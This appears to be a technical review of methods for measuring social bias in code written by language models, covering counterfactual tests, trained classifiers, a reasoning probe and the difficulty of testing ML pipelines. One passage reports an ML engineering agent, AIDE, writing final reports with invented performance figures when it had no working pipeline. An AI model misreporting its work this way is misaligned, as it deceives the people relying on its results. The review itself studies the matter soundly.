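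The format of the prompts may encourage bias. In the published journalist example, the only options for major are journalism and communication, and the only options for communication skill are high and very high. Every candidate is qualified, so a model that must write a condition for selecting suitable people has little to use except demographic attributes. If many tasks look like this, the bias rates will be higher than in ordinary programming.

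Rabbi and colleagues, who extended this work in May 2026, report results for four older models, with five snippets per task. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is:

| Model | CBS at temperature 1.0 | CBS at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.58% | 69.12% |
| codechat-bison (PaLM 2) | 40.06% | 19.36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 38.60% |
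| CodeLlama-70B | 28.34% | 65.19% |

CodeLlama was the least biased model at the higher temperature and the second most biased at the lower one. A ranking of models by CBS therefore holds only for the temperature used.

Running the code also shows which group benefits. The study's Bias Leaning Score is the share of biased snippets that favour a given group, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shows how one-sided the bias is. Only 4.31% of Claude 3 Haiku's snippets were biased by race, but its gap was 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest among the four models. Its biased snippets mostly favoured Hispanic and Asian people, while GPT-3.5-turbo's favoured Black people and codechat-bison's favoured white people.

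Rabbi and colleagues calculate the CBS only over snippets that run, whereas Huang and colleagues have people judge the rest. Excluding failed snippets makes little difference when nearly all the code runs, but it complicates an experiment in which Rabbi and colleagues gave several copies of GPT-3.5-turbo roles on a software team, such as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester. The full team's CBS was 24.49%, and it fell to 20.78% without the tester. The researchers suggest that the tester's work may introduce bias. But 86% of the full team's snippets ran, compared with 74% without the tester, so the two scores exclude different shares of the code.

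They also compare the full team with ordinary prompting, which had a CBS of 60.58%. The developer working alone in the same framework is a closer comparison. Its CBS was 35.95%, which suggests that adding the other roles lowers CBS by about 11 percentage points.

### Changing one attribute in real records

Chen and colleagues test the code on people from existing datasets rather than on every combination of values. In their June 2026 study, GPT-4o and Gemini write 100 functions for each dataset and prompt. For credit risk, the researchers take the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset, copy each person's record once for every other value of the protected attribute, and count the people whose outcome changes. They then apply their 10% threshold, but a rule that affects only a rare kind of person can fall below it.

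With this approach, adding another attribute to the function doesn't multiply the number of tests. The approach also measures how many people a rule would affect in a realistic population, whereas the eight failures out of 72 in the employability example don't measure how common such candidates are.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on bias in GPT-4o's credit functions. When the prompt told the model to use all the listed attributes, 62% of the functions were biased by sex. This fell to 21% when the model could choose among the attributes, and to 1% when it first had to propose the attributes it thought necessary. No function was biased by sex when the prompt explained that sex was protected. But on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, asking the model to propose attributes first raised the rate of race bias from 7% to 80%.

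When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use to predict income from the Adult data, 99% of its functions were biased by age, 93% by marital status and 78% by sex, but none by race. Gemini's results were similar. Both models seem to have learned to avoid race in this task more than other protected attributes.

Chen and colleagues also measure how small a change is enough to alter a decision. For a person and an attribute with k possible values, the minimum change ratio is

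- the smallest number of steps that changes the outcome, divided by k, if the values have an order
- 1/k, if the values have no order and some change alters the outcome
- 1, if no change alters the outcome.

For example, the credit data has four ordered levels of job skill. If moving a person up one level changes the decision, the ratio is 0.25, and if it takes two levels, the ratio is 0.5. The researchers average the ratio over people and functions, so a lower average means the attribute has a stronger influence on the decision. For income prediction, the average was 0.569 for marital status, 0.707 for age, 0.835 for sex, 0.997 for region and 0.998 for race.

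They say these figures are only useful for comparing attributes, but the number of values each attribute has distorts even that comparison. Sex has two values in the data, so its ratio can't fall below 0.5 even if changing it alters every decision, while an unordered attribute with eight values can reach 0.125. An average of 0.835 for sex means that changing it altered about a third of decisions. An eight-valued attribute that altered the same share would score 0.71 and appear considerably more influential. The share of decisions that change would be easier to interpret.

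### Dependence is not the same as injustice

A changed output proves that the decision depends on the attribute, but not that the dependence is unfair. The employability function prefers people aged 30 to 50 and requires an advanced degree. Eight of the 72 tests for age fail, and so do eight of the 72 tests for education, so the failure counts don't distinguish the age preference from the degree requirement.

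Only the list of protected attributes could separate biased functions from those that use an attribute for a legitimate reason. Huang and colleagues include education on their list, so they count 30.54% of GPT-4's functions as biased by education, though some of these may only have asked for a relevant qualification. These functions also add to the overall CBS, which counts a function as biased if it fails for any attribute on the list.

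Chen and colleagues ran their test on every column of the credit data as if each were protected. When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use, the test classified 90% of its functions as biased by the size of the loan and 90% as biased by its duration. They point out that a lender has good reason to consider such attributes.

Even age can be a legitimate ground for a decision. If a health programme invites people over 50 for cancer screening, changing a patient's age from 45 to 55 should change the output. Rabbi and colleagues decide task by task which attributes are legitimate, which is better than using one fixed list but still relies on the researchers' judgement. More sophisticated definitions don't remove the need for that judgement, and Kusner and colleagues also take the protected attributes as given.

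An unchanged output doesn't prove fairness either, since a rule may use a proxy. Rabbi and colleagues add that their tests don't capture intersectional bias, which depends on a combination of attributes, but this is probably too pessimistic. Suppose a function rejects only women over 60. Solar tests every combination of values, so it compares a woman over 60 with a man of the same age and with a younger woman, and the outcome differs both times. Solar would report bias by gender and by age, though not that only older women are affected. The approach of Chen and colleagues could miss the gender bias, because changing people's sex would alter the outcome only for those over 60, who may make up less than 10% of the dataset.

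### How the test differs from counterfactual fairness

A counterfactual test is easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness because the names are similar. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that would be the same if the applicant's race were different, "provided all other attributes remain constant". This example describes the counterfactual test, which is simpler. Attributes that race influences can also change under Kusner and colleagues' criterion for counterfactual fairness.

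Their example of insurance for red cars shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose each driver belongs to group 0 or group 1, and that the insurer knows how strongly a driver prefers red cars but not how aggressively they drive. In an invented causal model,

red = aggression + group

so members of group 1 like red cars more, although only aggression causes accidents. The insurer could set its prices in either of these ways:

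```python
def premium_a(red, group):
    return 100 + 10 * red

def premium_b(red, group):
    return 100 + 10 * (red - group)
```

Take a driver in group 1 whose preference for red is 3. To find out what she would have paid as a member of group 0, Kusner and colleagues would reason in three steps:

1. Infer what the insurer can't observe. Her aggression is 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change her group to 0 and leave her aggression at 2.
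3. Recalculate everything that depends on the group. Her preference for red becomes 2 + 0 = 2, and the insurer prices her on that basis.

A counterfactual test of the code would change her group and leave her preference for red at 3. The results are opposite:

| Function | Actual premium | Group changed, red still 3 | Group changed, red recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| `premium_a` | 130 | 130 | 120 |
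| `premium_b` | 120 | 130 | 120 |

The code test passes `premium_a`, which never uses the group, and fails `premium_b`. By the causal criterion, `premium_a` is unfair because the driver pays 10 more than she would have in the other group, and `premium_b` is fair because it uses the group to cancel out an irrelevant taste in cars. Both results are correct because the code test checks whether the program uses the attribute directly, while the causal criterion is about how the same person would have been treated in another group.

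The causal criterion is closer to what people usually mean by discrimination, but it is hard to apply to generated code. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone first has to choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Data can't always settle that choice, because different causal models can fit the same observations and experiments equally well but imply different conclusions about which predictors are fair (Silva, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, 2024). Applying the criterion to SocialBias-Bench would require a defensible causal model for each kind of decision, so it is reasonable to use the simpler test.

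Silva also rejects a claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. Demographic parity only compares outcome rates between groups, so a predictor can satisfy it and still treat individuals unfairly under some causal model that fits the data. Ling and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, cite demographic parity as an inspiration, but their tests establish neither demographic parity nor counterfactual fairness.

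Holding everything else fixed can also produce unlikely people. Huang and colleagues describe a test that compares a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old, each with a PhD and five years' experience. If the outputs differ, the code uses age, but almost no real 20-year-old would be affected. Starting from real records reduces this problem without removing it. In the Adult data, changing a married man's marital status to "never married" leaves him listed as a husband in the relationship column.

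### Repairing code with failed tests

A failed test shows two specific people and the different answers the code gives them, which a text match or a general verdict of "biased" does not. A programmer can rerun the pair, find the rule responsible and check whether a fix worked, or pass the result back to the model that wrote the code.

Huang and colleagues used prompts to reduce bias in code from their five models. Before any repair, 59.88% of GPT-4's functions were biased by at least one attribute. A prompt that told the model to think step by step and avoid attributes that might cause bias reduced this to 32.34%. When the same prompt also included the test results, the rate fell to 4.79%. For GPT-4-turbo, the rate fell from 76.05% to 27.54% without the results and to 0.30% with them. The results probably helped because models often failed to detect bias in their own code, as GPT-3.5-turbo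 did when the researchers asked it to check.

Solar's feedback had a similar effect. Ling and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo which attributes had failed and asked it to revise the code. The CBS fell from 60.58% to 29.15% after one round, 15.39% after two and 8.77% after three. Most of the remaining bias concerned employment status. Vaguer instructions to think step by step and "ensure fairness" raised the same model's CBS to 72.65%.

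These reductions may be overstated because the researchers used the same tests to guide the repairs and to score them. If the tests miss a rule about people over 65 before the repair, they will miss it afterwards too. A repair can also change what the function does apart from the bias. When Huang and colleagues compared ten randomly chosen functions with their repaired versions, three of the repaired versions no longer did the same job.

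The experiments also do not show that the failing pair itself helps. The feedback also identified the attribute at fault, which a text matcher can do without running the code, and Rabbi and colleagues later reduced bias with an agent that only reads the code. Numerical feedback was less reliable. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the share of people whose outcome changed and let it revise its income functions up to five times. The rate of sex bias fell from 78% to 4%, but age bias fell only from 99% to 47%. Showing the model three unbiased functions with written reasoning, and no test results, reduced age bias to 6%.

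## Training a classifier on labelled snippets

People label a set of snippets as biased or unbiased, and a small language model learns to predict the labels from the text. The trained classifier can then label thousands of new snippets. The code does not need to follow a fixed format or run. The classifier's accuracy depends on the quality of the labels and on how closely the new snippets resemble the ones people labelled. Liu and colleagues trained such a classifier for the 2023 study that introduced the CBS.

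### Prompts that already judge people

Their prompts all follow the pattern of the earlier `find_disgusting_people` example, in which the functions about cars and apples come before an unfinished one about people:

```python
def find_ADJ_people(people, HumanAttribute):
```

`ADJ` was one of 49 adjectives. Twenty-five were negative words, such as "lazy" and "disgusting", that RoBERTa, an earlier language model, produced when filling gaps in sentences about demographic groups. Ten more negative words and ten positive ones came from lists used in sentiment research, and the other four were "worse", "worst", "better" and "best". `HumanAttribute` was ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, age, politics or occupation. Combining the 49 adjectives with the eight attributes gave 392 prompts, and each model completed every prompt ten times, for 3,920 snippets per model.

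The two functions about cars and apples have a large effect. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues varied the number of complete functions in the prompt:

| CBS by number of complete functions | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 0.00 | 8.53 | 31.55 | 40.01 |
| CodeGen | 0.00 | 14.05 | 39.30 | 52.63 |

When both functions were about people instead of cars and apples, the scores rose to 55.75 and 63.42. Without the example functions, neither model produced any biased code. The examples compare an attribute with a fixed value, as in `car[dynamic] == 'weak'`, so they show the model what to write next, although Liu and colleagues describe their two-function prompt as a weak one that still elicits severe bias.

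### The labels and the three classifiers

Three computer science postgraduates labelled the 7,840 snippets from InCoder and CodeGen, and a majority vote decided each label. Liu and colleagues then split the snippets at random into 5,488 for training, 1,568 for validation and 784 for testing.

They compared three classifiers. Two were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time. One LSTM started with random numbers to represent each word, and the other started with numbers from word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways. The third was BERT-Base, a language model pre-trained on general text, which they trained further on the labelled snippets.

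| Classifier | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, random word representations | 57.27% | 58.04% |
| LSTM, word2vec | 83.04% | 79.85% |
| BERT-Base | 95.47% | 96.05% |

The first LSTM learned almost nothing useful. It did about as well on the test set as always choosing the more common label, which would have scored 59.6%. BERT-Base got only 31 of the 784 snippets wrong. Pre-training probably helped by giving the classifier some information about words such as "Muslim" and "Hispanic" before it was trained on the labelled snippets.

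The 96% was measured on a random split, so the training set almost certainly contained other completions of nearly every prompt in the test set. The figure therefore doesn't show how well the classifier handles new prompts, let alone other kinds of code.

### The Code Bias Score and the UnFairness Score

The classifier gives each snippet a probability of being biased. N_b in the CBS formula, N_b / N, is then the number of snippets with a probability of at least one half.

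The UnFairness Score (UFS) measures which of two groups the biased snippets name more often:

UFS = (f₁ − f₂) / max(f₁, f₂), where fᵢ = Nᵢ / N_bias

Nᵢ is the number of biased snippets directed at group i, and N_bias is the total number of biased snippets. Suppose a model produces 200 biased snippets, of which 76 are directed at white people and 100 at Black people. Then f₁ is 0.38, f₂ is 0.50, and the UFS is −0.12 / 0.50 = −0.24.

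Liu and colleagues report exactly this value for the larger InCoder model with RoBERTa's negative adjectives. By their formula, a negative score means that the code named Black people more often, but they interpret it as harsher judgement of white people.

A UFS of 1 or −1 means that only one of the two groups appeared. Because "worse" and "worst" together yield only 20 snippets per attribute, a single snippet could produce such an extreme score.

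The third metric is the standard deviation of how often the code names each group. It is zero if every group appears equally often. The published value for gender is 54.34 in one case, but the standard deviation of percentages can't exceed 50, so the values are probably based on raw counts. That would make them larger for the 25 RoBERTa adjectives than for the few comparatives, regardless of how biased the code is.

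### Classifier scores against human scores

To check the CBS, people labelled five of the ten snippets for each prompt. The classifier and the human labels put the six models in the same order:

| Model | Classifier CBS | Human CBS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 9.36 | 5.69 | +3.67 |
| InCoder-1.3B | 23.52 | 28.90 | −5.38 |
| InCoder-6.7B | 32.55 | 38.73 | −6.18 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | 45.15 | 48.45 | −3.30 |
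| CodeGen-6.1B | 62.65 | 68.25 | −5.60 |
| Codex | 82.64 | 84.03 | −1.39 |

Randomly choosing which snippets people label would rarely shift a score by more than about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the gap for Codex but not for the other five models.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two sets of scores are basically consistent and that this validates the classifier. For comparing these models it probably does. For judging single snippets the evidence is much weaker, because false alarms and misses can cancel out in the CBS:

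classifier CBS − human CBS = 100 × (false alarms − misses) / N

The gap for Codex is about 14 snippets per 1,000, which could come from 14 misses and no false alarms, or from 100 misses and 86 false alarms.

On CodeGen-6.1B, the classifier scored 8.75 points below the human labels for the ten randomly chosen negative adjectives but 7.81 points above them for the comparatives. These errors partly cancel out in the overall gap of 5.60 points, although the comparatives make up a small part of the data.

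The averages set some limits on precision and recall. The classifier flagged 9.36% of CodeGen-350M's snippets, but only about 5.69% were biased, so its precision was at most 5.69 / 9.36, or about 61%. It flagged 32.55% of InCoder-6.7B's snippets, but about 38.73% were biased, so its recall was at most 32.55 / 38.73, or about 84%. It must also have got at least roughly 6% of those snippets wrong, compared with 4% on the test set.

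Precision was low on CodeGen-350M because biased code was rare in its output. The excess of 3.67 points corresponds to false alarms on about 4% of the unbiased snippets. The same rate would hardly affect precision on Codex, which produced only 16 unbiased snippets per 100. A classifier that performs well on prompts designed to elicit bias could therefore be wrong about most of the snippets it flags in ordinary code.

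### A label that is close to a keyword rule

The annotators did not have to decide whether a function treats people unfairly. Liu and colleagues told them to mark a snippet as biased if it contained a valid demographic term for the attribute in the prompt. Their published examples for `find_sick_people(people, ethnicity)` include these conditions:

| Condition the model wrote | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
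| `person[ethnicity] == 'black'` | Biased | Names an ethnic group |
| `person[ethnicity] == 'ethnicity'` | Acceptable | Repeats the attribute |
| `person[ethnicity] == 'sick'` | Acceptable | Repeats the adjective |

This rule suits these prompts because the function's name already describes the selected people as sick, so that judgement applies to any group the model specifies.

Liu and colleagues did not include a list of demographic terms in their comparison, but one might have done nearly as well as BERT. BERT may do better on terms that a list would leave out, such as "Moroccan", "hawaiian" and "not caucasian", which all appeared in CodeGen's completions.

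The rule fits neutral tasks less well. A function that counts Hispanic applicants to check whether a company invites enough of them to interview names a group, so the rule would label it biased. The earlier scholarship function gives an extra point if `a.sx == 1`, which favours one sex without naming it, so the rule would label it acceptable. BERT might not repeat these mistakes exactly, but its training data included no neutral tasks.

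The rule also complicates the finding that larger models are more biased. CodeGen's CBS rose from 9.36 at 350 million parameters to 62.65 at 6.1 billion, while the share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 12.76% to 26.13%. Since the prompt calls for a group, output is labelled "acceptable" mainly when it repeats a word from the prompt or is meaningless, which happens more often with weaker models. Part of the increase in CBS therefore probably reflects that larger models are better at completing the pattern.

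Bui and colleagues gave realistic decision tasks to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model was the most biased and the 14-billion-parameter model the least, so bias did not increase steadily with size.

*A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) shows that a different definition of bias can change the labels completely. Basha and colleagues relabelled 784 snippets from a set of 7,840. They credit the data to Huang and colleagues, but the sizes and the example `find_superficial_people(people, ethnicity)` match the data from Liu and colleagues. The original annotators had split their 784 test snippets 467 to 317 between the two labels. Basha and colleagues found "naming/documentation bias", where a name or comment links an attribute to a positive or negative description, in all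 784.

That result reflects the prompts more than the models, because the researchers wrote the function names themselves. Basha and colleagues also report that over 20% of the snippets originally labelled unbiased contained subtle bias, particularly in names and documentation. This is hard to reconcile with the first figure, which implies that all of them did. A classifier trained on the new labels could reach perfect accuracy for naming bias by flagging every snippet.

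### What the labels cost

Liu and colleagues paid $0.05 per annotation and expected each to take 20 seconds, which is equivalent to $9 an hour. They collected 29,400 annotations for the human evaluation, so the cost was

- 29,400 × $0.05 = $1,470
- 29,400 × 20 seconds = 588,000 seconds, or about 163 hours.

Each of the three annotators would have worked for about 54 hours. The paper gives the number of snippets as 8,900, but this is probably a typo for 9,800, since three labels for each of 9,800 snippets would make 29,400.

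Labelling the classifier's own dataset was a separate task. Three labels for each of its 7,840 snippets come to another 23,520 annotations, which at the same rates would cost $1,176 and take about 131 hours. If no label was used for both tasks, labelling cost $2,646 and took 294 hours in total.

This is cheap for a research project, but only because annotators can spot a demographic term in seconds. If they needed five minutes to work out whether an attribute affects a decision, the 7,840 snippets would take 1,960 hours and cost $17,640 at the same hourly pay. Annotators also need training to apply more detailed labels. In the study by Basha and colleagues, the two annotators compared and discussed their answers over five rounds of about 30 snippets each before they applied the categories consistently. Bui and colleagues point out that, for ML pipelines, someone would first have to label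 examples of many different forms.

### How well the evidence supports the objections

Huang and colleagues object that the detection method "can be inaccurate" but give no error rate. The best evidence for this comes from the original study, where the classifier made 31 errors on the test set and its scores differed from human scores. The result for CodeGen-350M also shows that false alarms can be a serious problem where bias is rare.

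A second objection concerns the prompts. Ling and colleagues criticise function signatures that contain negative adjectives and take a protected attribute as a parameter, and they designed Solar's prompts to avoid both. Rabbi and colleagues also call the earlier prompts simplified. The criticism of negative adjectives is slightly overstated, since 12 of the 49 adjectives were positive, but the broader objection is supported by the pilot study, in which adding example functions raised InCoder's CBS from 0 to 40 without any change to the model.

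The training data contains unrealistic prompts, but researchers could train a new classifier on better examples. Basha and colleagues prefer to give a large language model instructions and a few examples, without any training. They argue that further training may suppress information the model needs to recognise subtle bias. They cite research on other tasks to support this, but did not train a classifier on their own labels to compare the two approaches.

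A classifier may also become outdated as code models change, though a change of task is probably a bigger problem. In the only direct test, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on code from InCoder and CodeGen, and its average for Codex was within 1.4 points of the human score. This is only mildly reassuring, because Codex was completing the same prompts in the same format. A current model asked for a lending function might return several classes and a lookup table, and the training data contains nothing similar.

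### A trained detector that reads reasoning

Sun and colleagues built a more recent detector as part of ProbeDebias, their method for reducing bias in code from models that reason first. It reads the model's reasoning and never sees the code, so it can intervene before the model has written any. It works as follows:

1. It adds a fixed sentence, the probe, to the end of the reasoning: "Note that this reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes."
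2. It measures how well the code model predicts each token of that sentence.
3. It flags the reasoning as biased if the sentence was easy to predict.

The idea is that the sentence follows naturally from biased reasoning and contradicts unbiased reasoning. If the probe has m tokens and the model gives token t the probability pₜ, the average loss is

ℓ = −(log p₁ + … + log p_m) / m

A low loss means that the sentence was easy to predict. For training, Sun and colleagues convert the loss into a score between 0 and 1:

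s = 2 / (1 + exp(βℓ))

The constant β controls how quickly the score falls as the loss rises. With β = 1, a loss of 0.2 gives a score of 0.90 and a loss of 3 gives 0.09. Training pushes the score towards 1 for biased reasoning and towards 0 for unbiased reasoning. It changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights (about 31 MB), and leaves the code model unchanged.

Sun and colleagues trained the detector on reasoning from four models and tested it on reasoning from five others. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

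| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | 68.86% |
| CodeBERT, trained on the labels | 80.62% |
| Word frequencies with a support vector machine | 82.05% |
| CodeGen, trained on the labels | 83.22% |
| Probe | 87.76% |

Most of the improvement over keyword matching comes simply from having labelled examples. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that predates modern language models, used little more than word counts and scored within about a point of CodeGen. The probe added another 4.5 points. The results suggest that a trained detector can work on code from new models, at least when the tasks stay the same.

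There were too many reasoning texts for people to read, so Sun and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.1, label them. Its labels matched human ones on 81.94% of a sample of 216 texts. They acknowledge that using one language model to judge another's bias may be circular.

The 87.76% therefore measures agreement with GPT-5.1, and agreement with people could be considerably lower. The probe's verdicts matched GPT-5.1's in 86.18% of cases. If the 216 examples are representative and the two sets of errors are independent, the probe would match human verdicts about 73% of the time. Depending on how the errors overlap, its agreement with people could be from 68% to 96%.

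Biased reasoning also predicts biased code imperfectly. In the medical tasks, GPT-5.1 labelled 74.3% of the reasoning as biased, while `get_score` found bias in 54% of the functions. Some models reason about a protected attribute but leave it out of the code, while others warn against bias and then write a biased rule.

When the probe flags a piece of reasoning, ProbeDebias has a larger model, Qwen3-Max, shorten it and remove the bias before the code model continues. Across the five test models, this reduced the average bias rate from 0.56 to 0.09 with almost no loss of code quality. But for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, shortening the flagged reasoning without any instruction to remove bias cut the rate from 0.58 to 0.30. Sun and colleagues did not report what happens if Qwen3-Max rewrites all the reasoning, flagged or not, so it is unclear how much the probe contributes. The method barely reduced bias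 on the 32 tasks from another benchmark, and it is also unclear whether detection or rewriting failed there.

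## Why code that trains a prediction model is harder to test

All three methods work best on code that contains its own decision rules. An ML pipeline gets its rules from data, after the language model has finished writing. Here is an invented one for a lender:

```python
def train_credit_model(path):
    columns = ["income", "savings", "postcode", "race", "repaid"]
    loans = pd.read_csv(path)[columns]
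    X = loans.drop(columns=["race", "repaid"])
    y = loans["repaid"]
    model = RandomForestClassifier()
    model.fit(X, y)
    return model
```

The code loads race with the other columns but drops it before training, so the random forest learns only from income, savings and postcode. Postcode may still act as a proxy for race.

### Three methods on one pipeline

A name match finds "race" twice and flags the snippet, which is the kind of false alarm Bui and colleagues warn about. A programmer could add a pattern for `drop`, but code can also delete the column with `del`, pick the other columns by position, or run a selector that keeps the columns most strongly associated with repayment. The selector's choice depends on the loan data, so the code alone doesn't show whether race is kept.

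Keyword matching can just as easily miss a demographic attribute that the model uses. If the function loaded the whole file and dropped only `repaid`, the model would train on every other column, including race, but the word "race" would appear nowhere in the code.

Static analysis can do better by following each column from the file to the call that trains the model. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) describes one such system, Vamsa, which builds a syntax tree and looks up each library function in a knowledge base to determine what it does. Its coverage in tests ranged from 74.48% to 97.08%. People must fill the knowledge base in advance, and Vamsa would also fail if a selector chose the columns at run time.

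To run a counterfactual test, the tester first needs a file of loan data with the column names the code expects. The function returns a trained model instead of a decision, so the tester also has to write code that prepares an applicant's record and runs the model on it. Other pipelines return an accuracy score or predictions for a held-out part of the data, and the tester has to handle each type of output differently.

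Once everything runs, the test should find no bias in the example, because the two versions of an applicant are identical without the race column. But the random forest has no fixed seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). If the tester trains it separately for each version, the two forests may give different predictions for a borderline applicant even though neither uses race, and the test will then report a bias that isn't there. The tester has to train the model once and use it for both versions, which requires finding where training ends in every snippet.

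Chen and colleagues avoid these problems by requiring in their prompts that each function be self-contained and deterministic and return a binary decision. The lender's pipeline meets none of these requirements.

A trained classifier doesn't need to run the code, but it needs labelled pipelines to learn from. Taking the word "race" out of the `drop` call reverses the correct label and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The classifier would have to learn that this word matters in this position, and that `del` or a selector can have the same effect as `drop`. The labelled examples would therefore have to cover many forms of pipeline. Bui and colleagues did not train such a classifier, so their study doesn't show how many examples would be enough.

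### What retraining costs

Bui and colleagues also call execution computationally expensive, because a tester has to train a model for every snippet. As an illustration, suppose that ten language models each write a pipeline for 350 prompts, which gives 3,500 snippets. Each pipeline tries 20 settings for its prediction model and checks every setting with 5-fold validation: it divides the training data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The number of times a model has to train is

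3,500 × 20 × 5 = 350,000 fits

A final fit with the best setting would add one more per snippet. Conditional code needs none of this.

How long 350,000 fits take depends on the model. If a simple logistic regression takes a tenth of a second to fit, one processor can finish them all in under ten hours. Neural networks are slower. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents an editor extension that trains a small network on a dataset to look for discrimination. Training took about 77 seconds on the Adult income data, and at that speed 350,000 fits would take about 312 days.

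The example also needs more computation than most of the code being tested. The main prompts that Bui and colleagues use don't ask for a search over settings, although their most complex variant does. With a single 77-second fit per snippet, training would take about 75 hours, which a research group could split between several machines. Bui and colleagues call the older methods both "expensive" and "infeasible". For small tables of data, the first is fair but the second is too strong.

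Testing takes more computing time when AI agents write the pipelines and improve them by trial and error. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, two agents built skin cancer classifiers in 28 runs each. Each run had up to 20 steps, and each step could take up to an hour on an A100, a data-centre processor. Together, the runs could take up to 1,120 hours for one task.

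Getting the code to run may be the bigger obstacle. Many scripts by AIDE, one of the agents, failed because AIDE launched them in a way that skipped their main block. In some runs, AIDE produced no working pipeline but still wrote a final report with invented performance figures, and the researchers had to patch it by hand. Bui and colleagues did not check whether their snippets run. They capped most at 512 tokens, so some longer pipelines may be incomplete.

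### What a test of a trained model measures

Even with free computing, a counterfactual test would answer a different question here. The text of conditional code fixes the function f in the formula f(np, p) ≠ f(np, p′). For a pipeline, f exists only after training, and it depends on the training data D and the random seed s. The condition for bias becomes

f_D,s(np, p) ≠ f_D,s(np, p′)

The same snippet can therefore be biased with one dataset and unbiased with another. Suppose a pipeline keeps race as a feature, coded as 0 or 1, and trains a logistic regression that approves a loan if

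0.04 × income + w × race − 2 ≥ 0

with income in thousands. Training sets the weight w according to the old loans:

| Weight on race | Income needed, group 0 | Income needed, group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 49,750 |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 30,000 |

The code is the same in all three rows. By the formula, the model is biased in the second and third rows, because an applicant who earns 49,900 gets a loan only in group 1. The second row would probably pass under the 10% threshold that Chen and colleagues use, since few people have incomes in such a narrow band.

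A standard logistic regression almost never learns a weight of exactly zero, so if testers may invent applicants, nearly every such pipeline with race as a feature will fail the strict formula. But a decision tree may never split on race, in which case race has no effect on its output. For some prediction models, including an attribute nearly guarantees that changing it will change the output for somebody, but doesn't determine how many people are affected.

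Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari's results show how much measured bias depends on the data. They trained the same small network on three datasets, then varied the protected attributes of sampled people and kept everything else fixed. For each person, they divided the lowest predicted probability of a good outcome by the highest. The ratio was 0.8 or less for 69.8% of people in the Adult data, 42.2% in a bank marketing dataset and 3.5% in the German credit data. They varied four attributes on Adult and two on each of the others, so the number of attributes can't explain the difference between the last two.

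The headline figures are quite different, with 96.0%, 51.6% and 100% of people facing discrimination. A person is counted as facing discrimination if the entropy of the average prediction across all versions of that person is above 0.1 bits. A network that gave every version a 50% chance would reach the maximum of 1 bit, even though the protected attributes made no difference. That probably explains the 100% for the German credit data, where the network was only 68.5% accurate and the ratio averaged 0.939, close to equal treatment.

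Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, can also change how a model treats the same person (*Rashomon Capacity*, 2022). *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) separates the randomness in training neural networks into that from the starting weights and that from the order of the training data. Fixing the seeds for both makes training repeatable.

A repeatable verdict may still be unrepresentative, because another seed might have produced the opposite one. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that variance between trained models is generally high on fairness benchmarks, and that this variance has muddled earlier conclusions about which models are fair. A tester could train each pipeline with ten seeds and report how often it is biased, but that would increase the illustrative 350,000 fits to 3.5 million.

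After training, a model's decisions are much more stable. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept trained models fixed and changed only the precision of the hardware's arithmetic. For one language model used as a classifier, a common lower-precision setting changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one processor and 39 on another.

A pipeline's code can also look fair even though its results are biased. In the skin cancer study, the most detailed instructions suggested specific techniques for making results fairer across skin tones. All of AIDE's pipelines then included such a technique, often giving more weight to skin tones that were rare in the training images. The gap in performance between skin tones did not shrink, even though the code appeared to address it. For the darkest skin, the classifiers often did little better than chance.

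### How often generated pipelines use protected attributes

Bui and colleagues avoid training by measuring something that the code alone can settle: whether a protected attribute is among the features. Their seven datasets cover decisions in areas where anti-discrimination law applies:

| Dataset | What the code predicts | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Rate of violent crime | Race, foreign-born |
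| COMPAS | Reoffending | Race, sex, age |
| Adult | Income | Race, sex, age |
| Employment | Employee performance | Sex, age, city |
| Insurance | Insurance charges | Sex, age, region |
| German Credit | Creditworthiness | Race, sex, age |
| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | Race, sex, age |

They themselves added race and sex to the German credit attributes. Each list also includes up to 11 ordinary attributes, such as savings or prior convictions, and three irrelevant ones: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. The attributes appear in random order, and the prompt allows the model to use any of them.

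The researchers wrote 50 versions of the task for each dataset, 350 prompts in total, with help from GPT-5.1 and under human supervision. Each prompt calls for either conditional statements or one of five prediction models: a neural network, a random forest, a support vector machine, a decision tree or a logistic regression. The researchers gave the prompts to ten language models, none of them still among the leading ones: GPT-5 Mini and nine open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

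The researchers calculated a separate CBS for each protected attribute by counting the snippets that use it. They had another language model identify which attributes each snippet uses, and it was 98% accurate on a hand-labelled sample.

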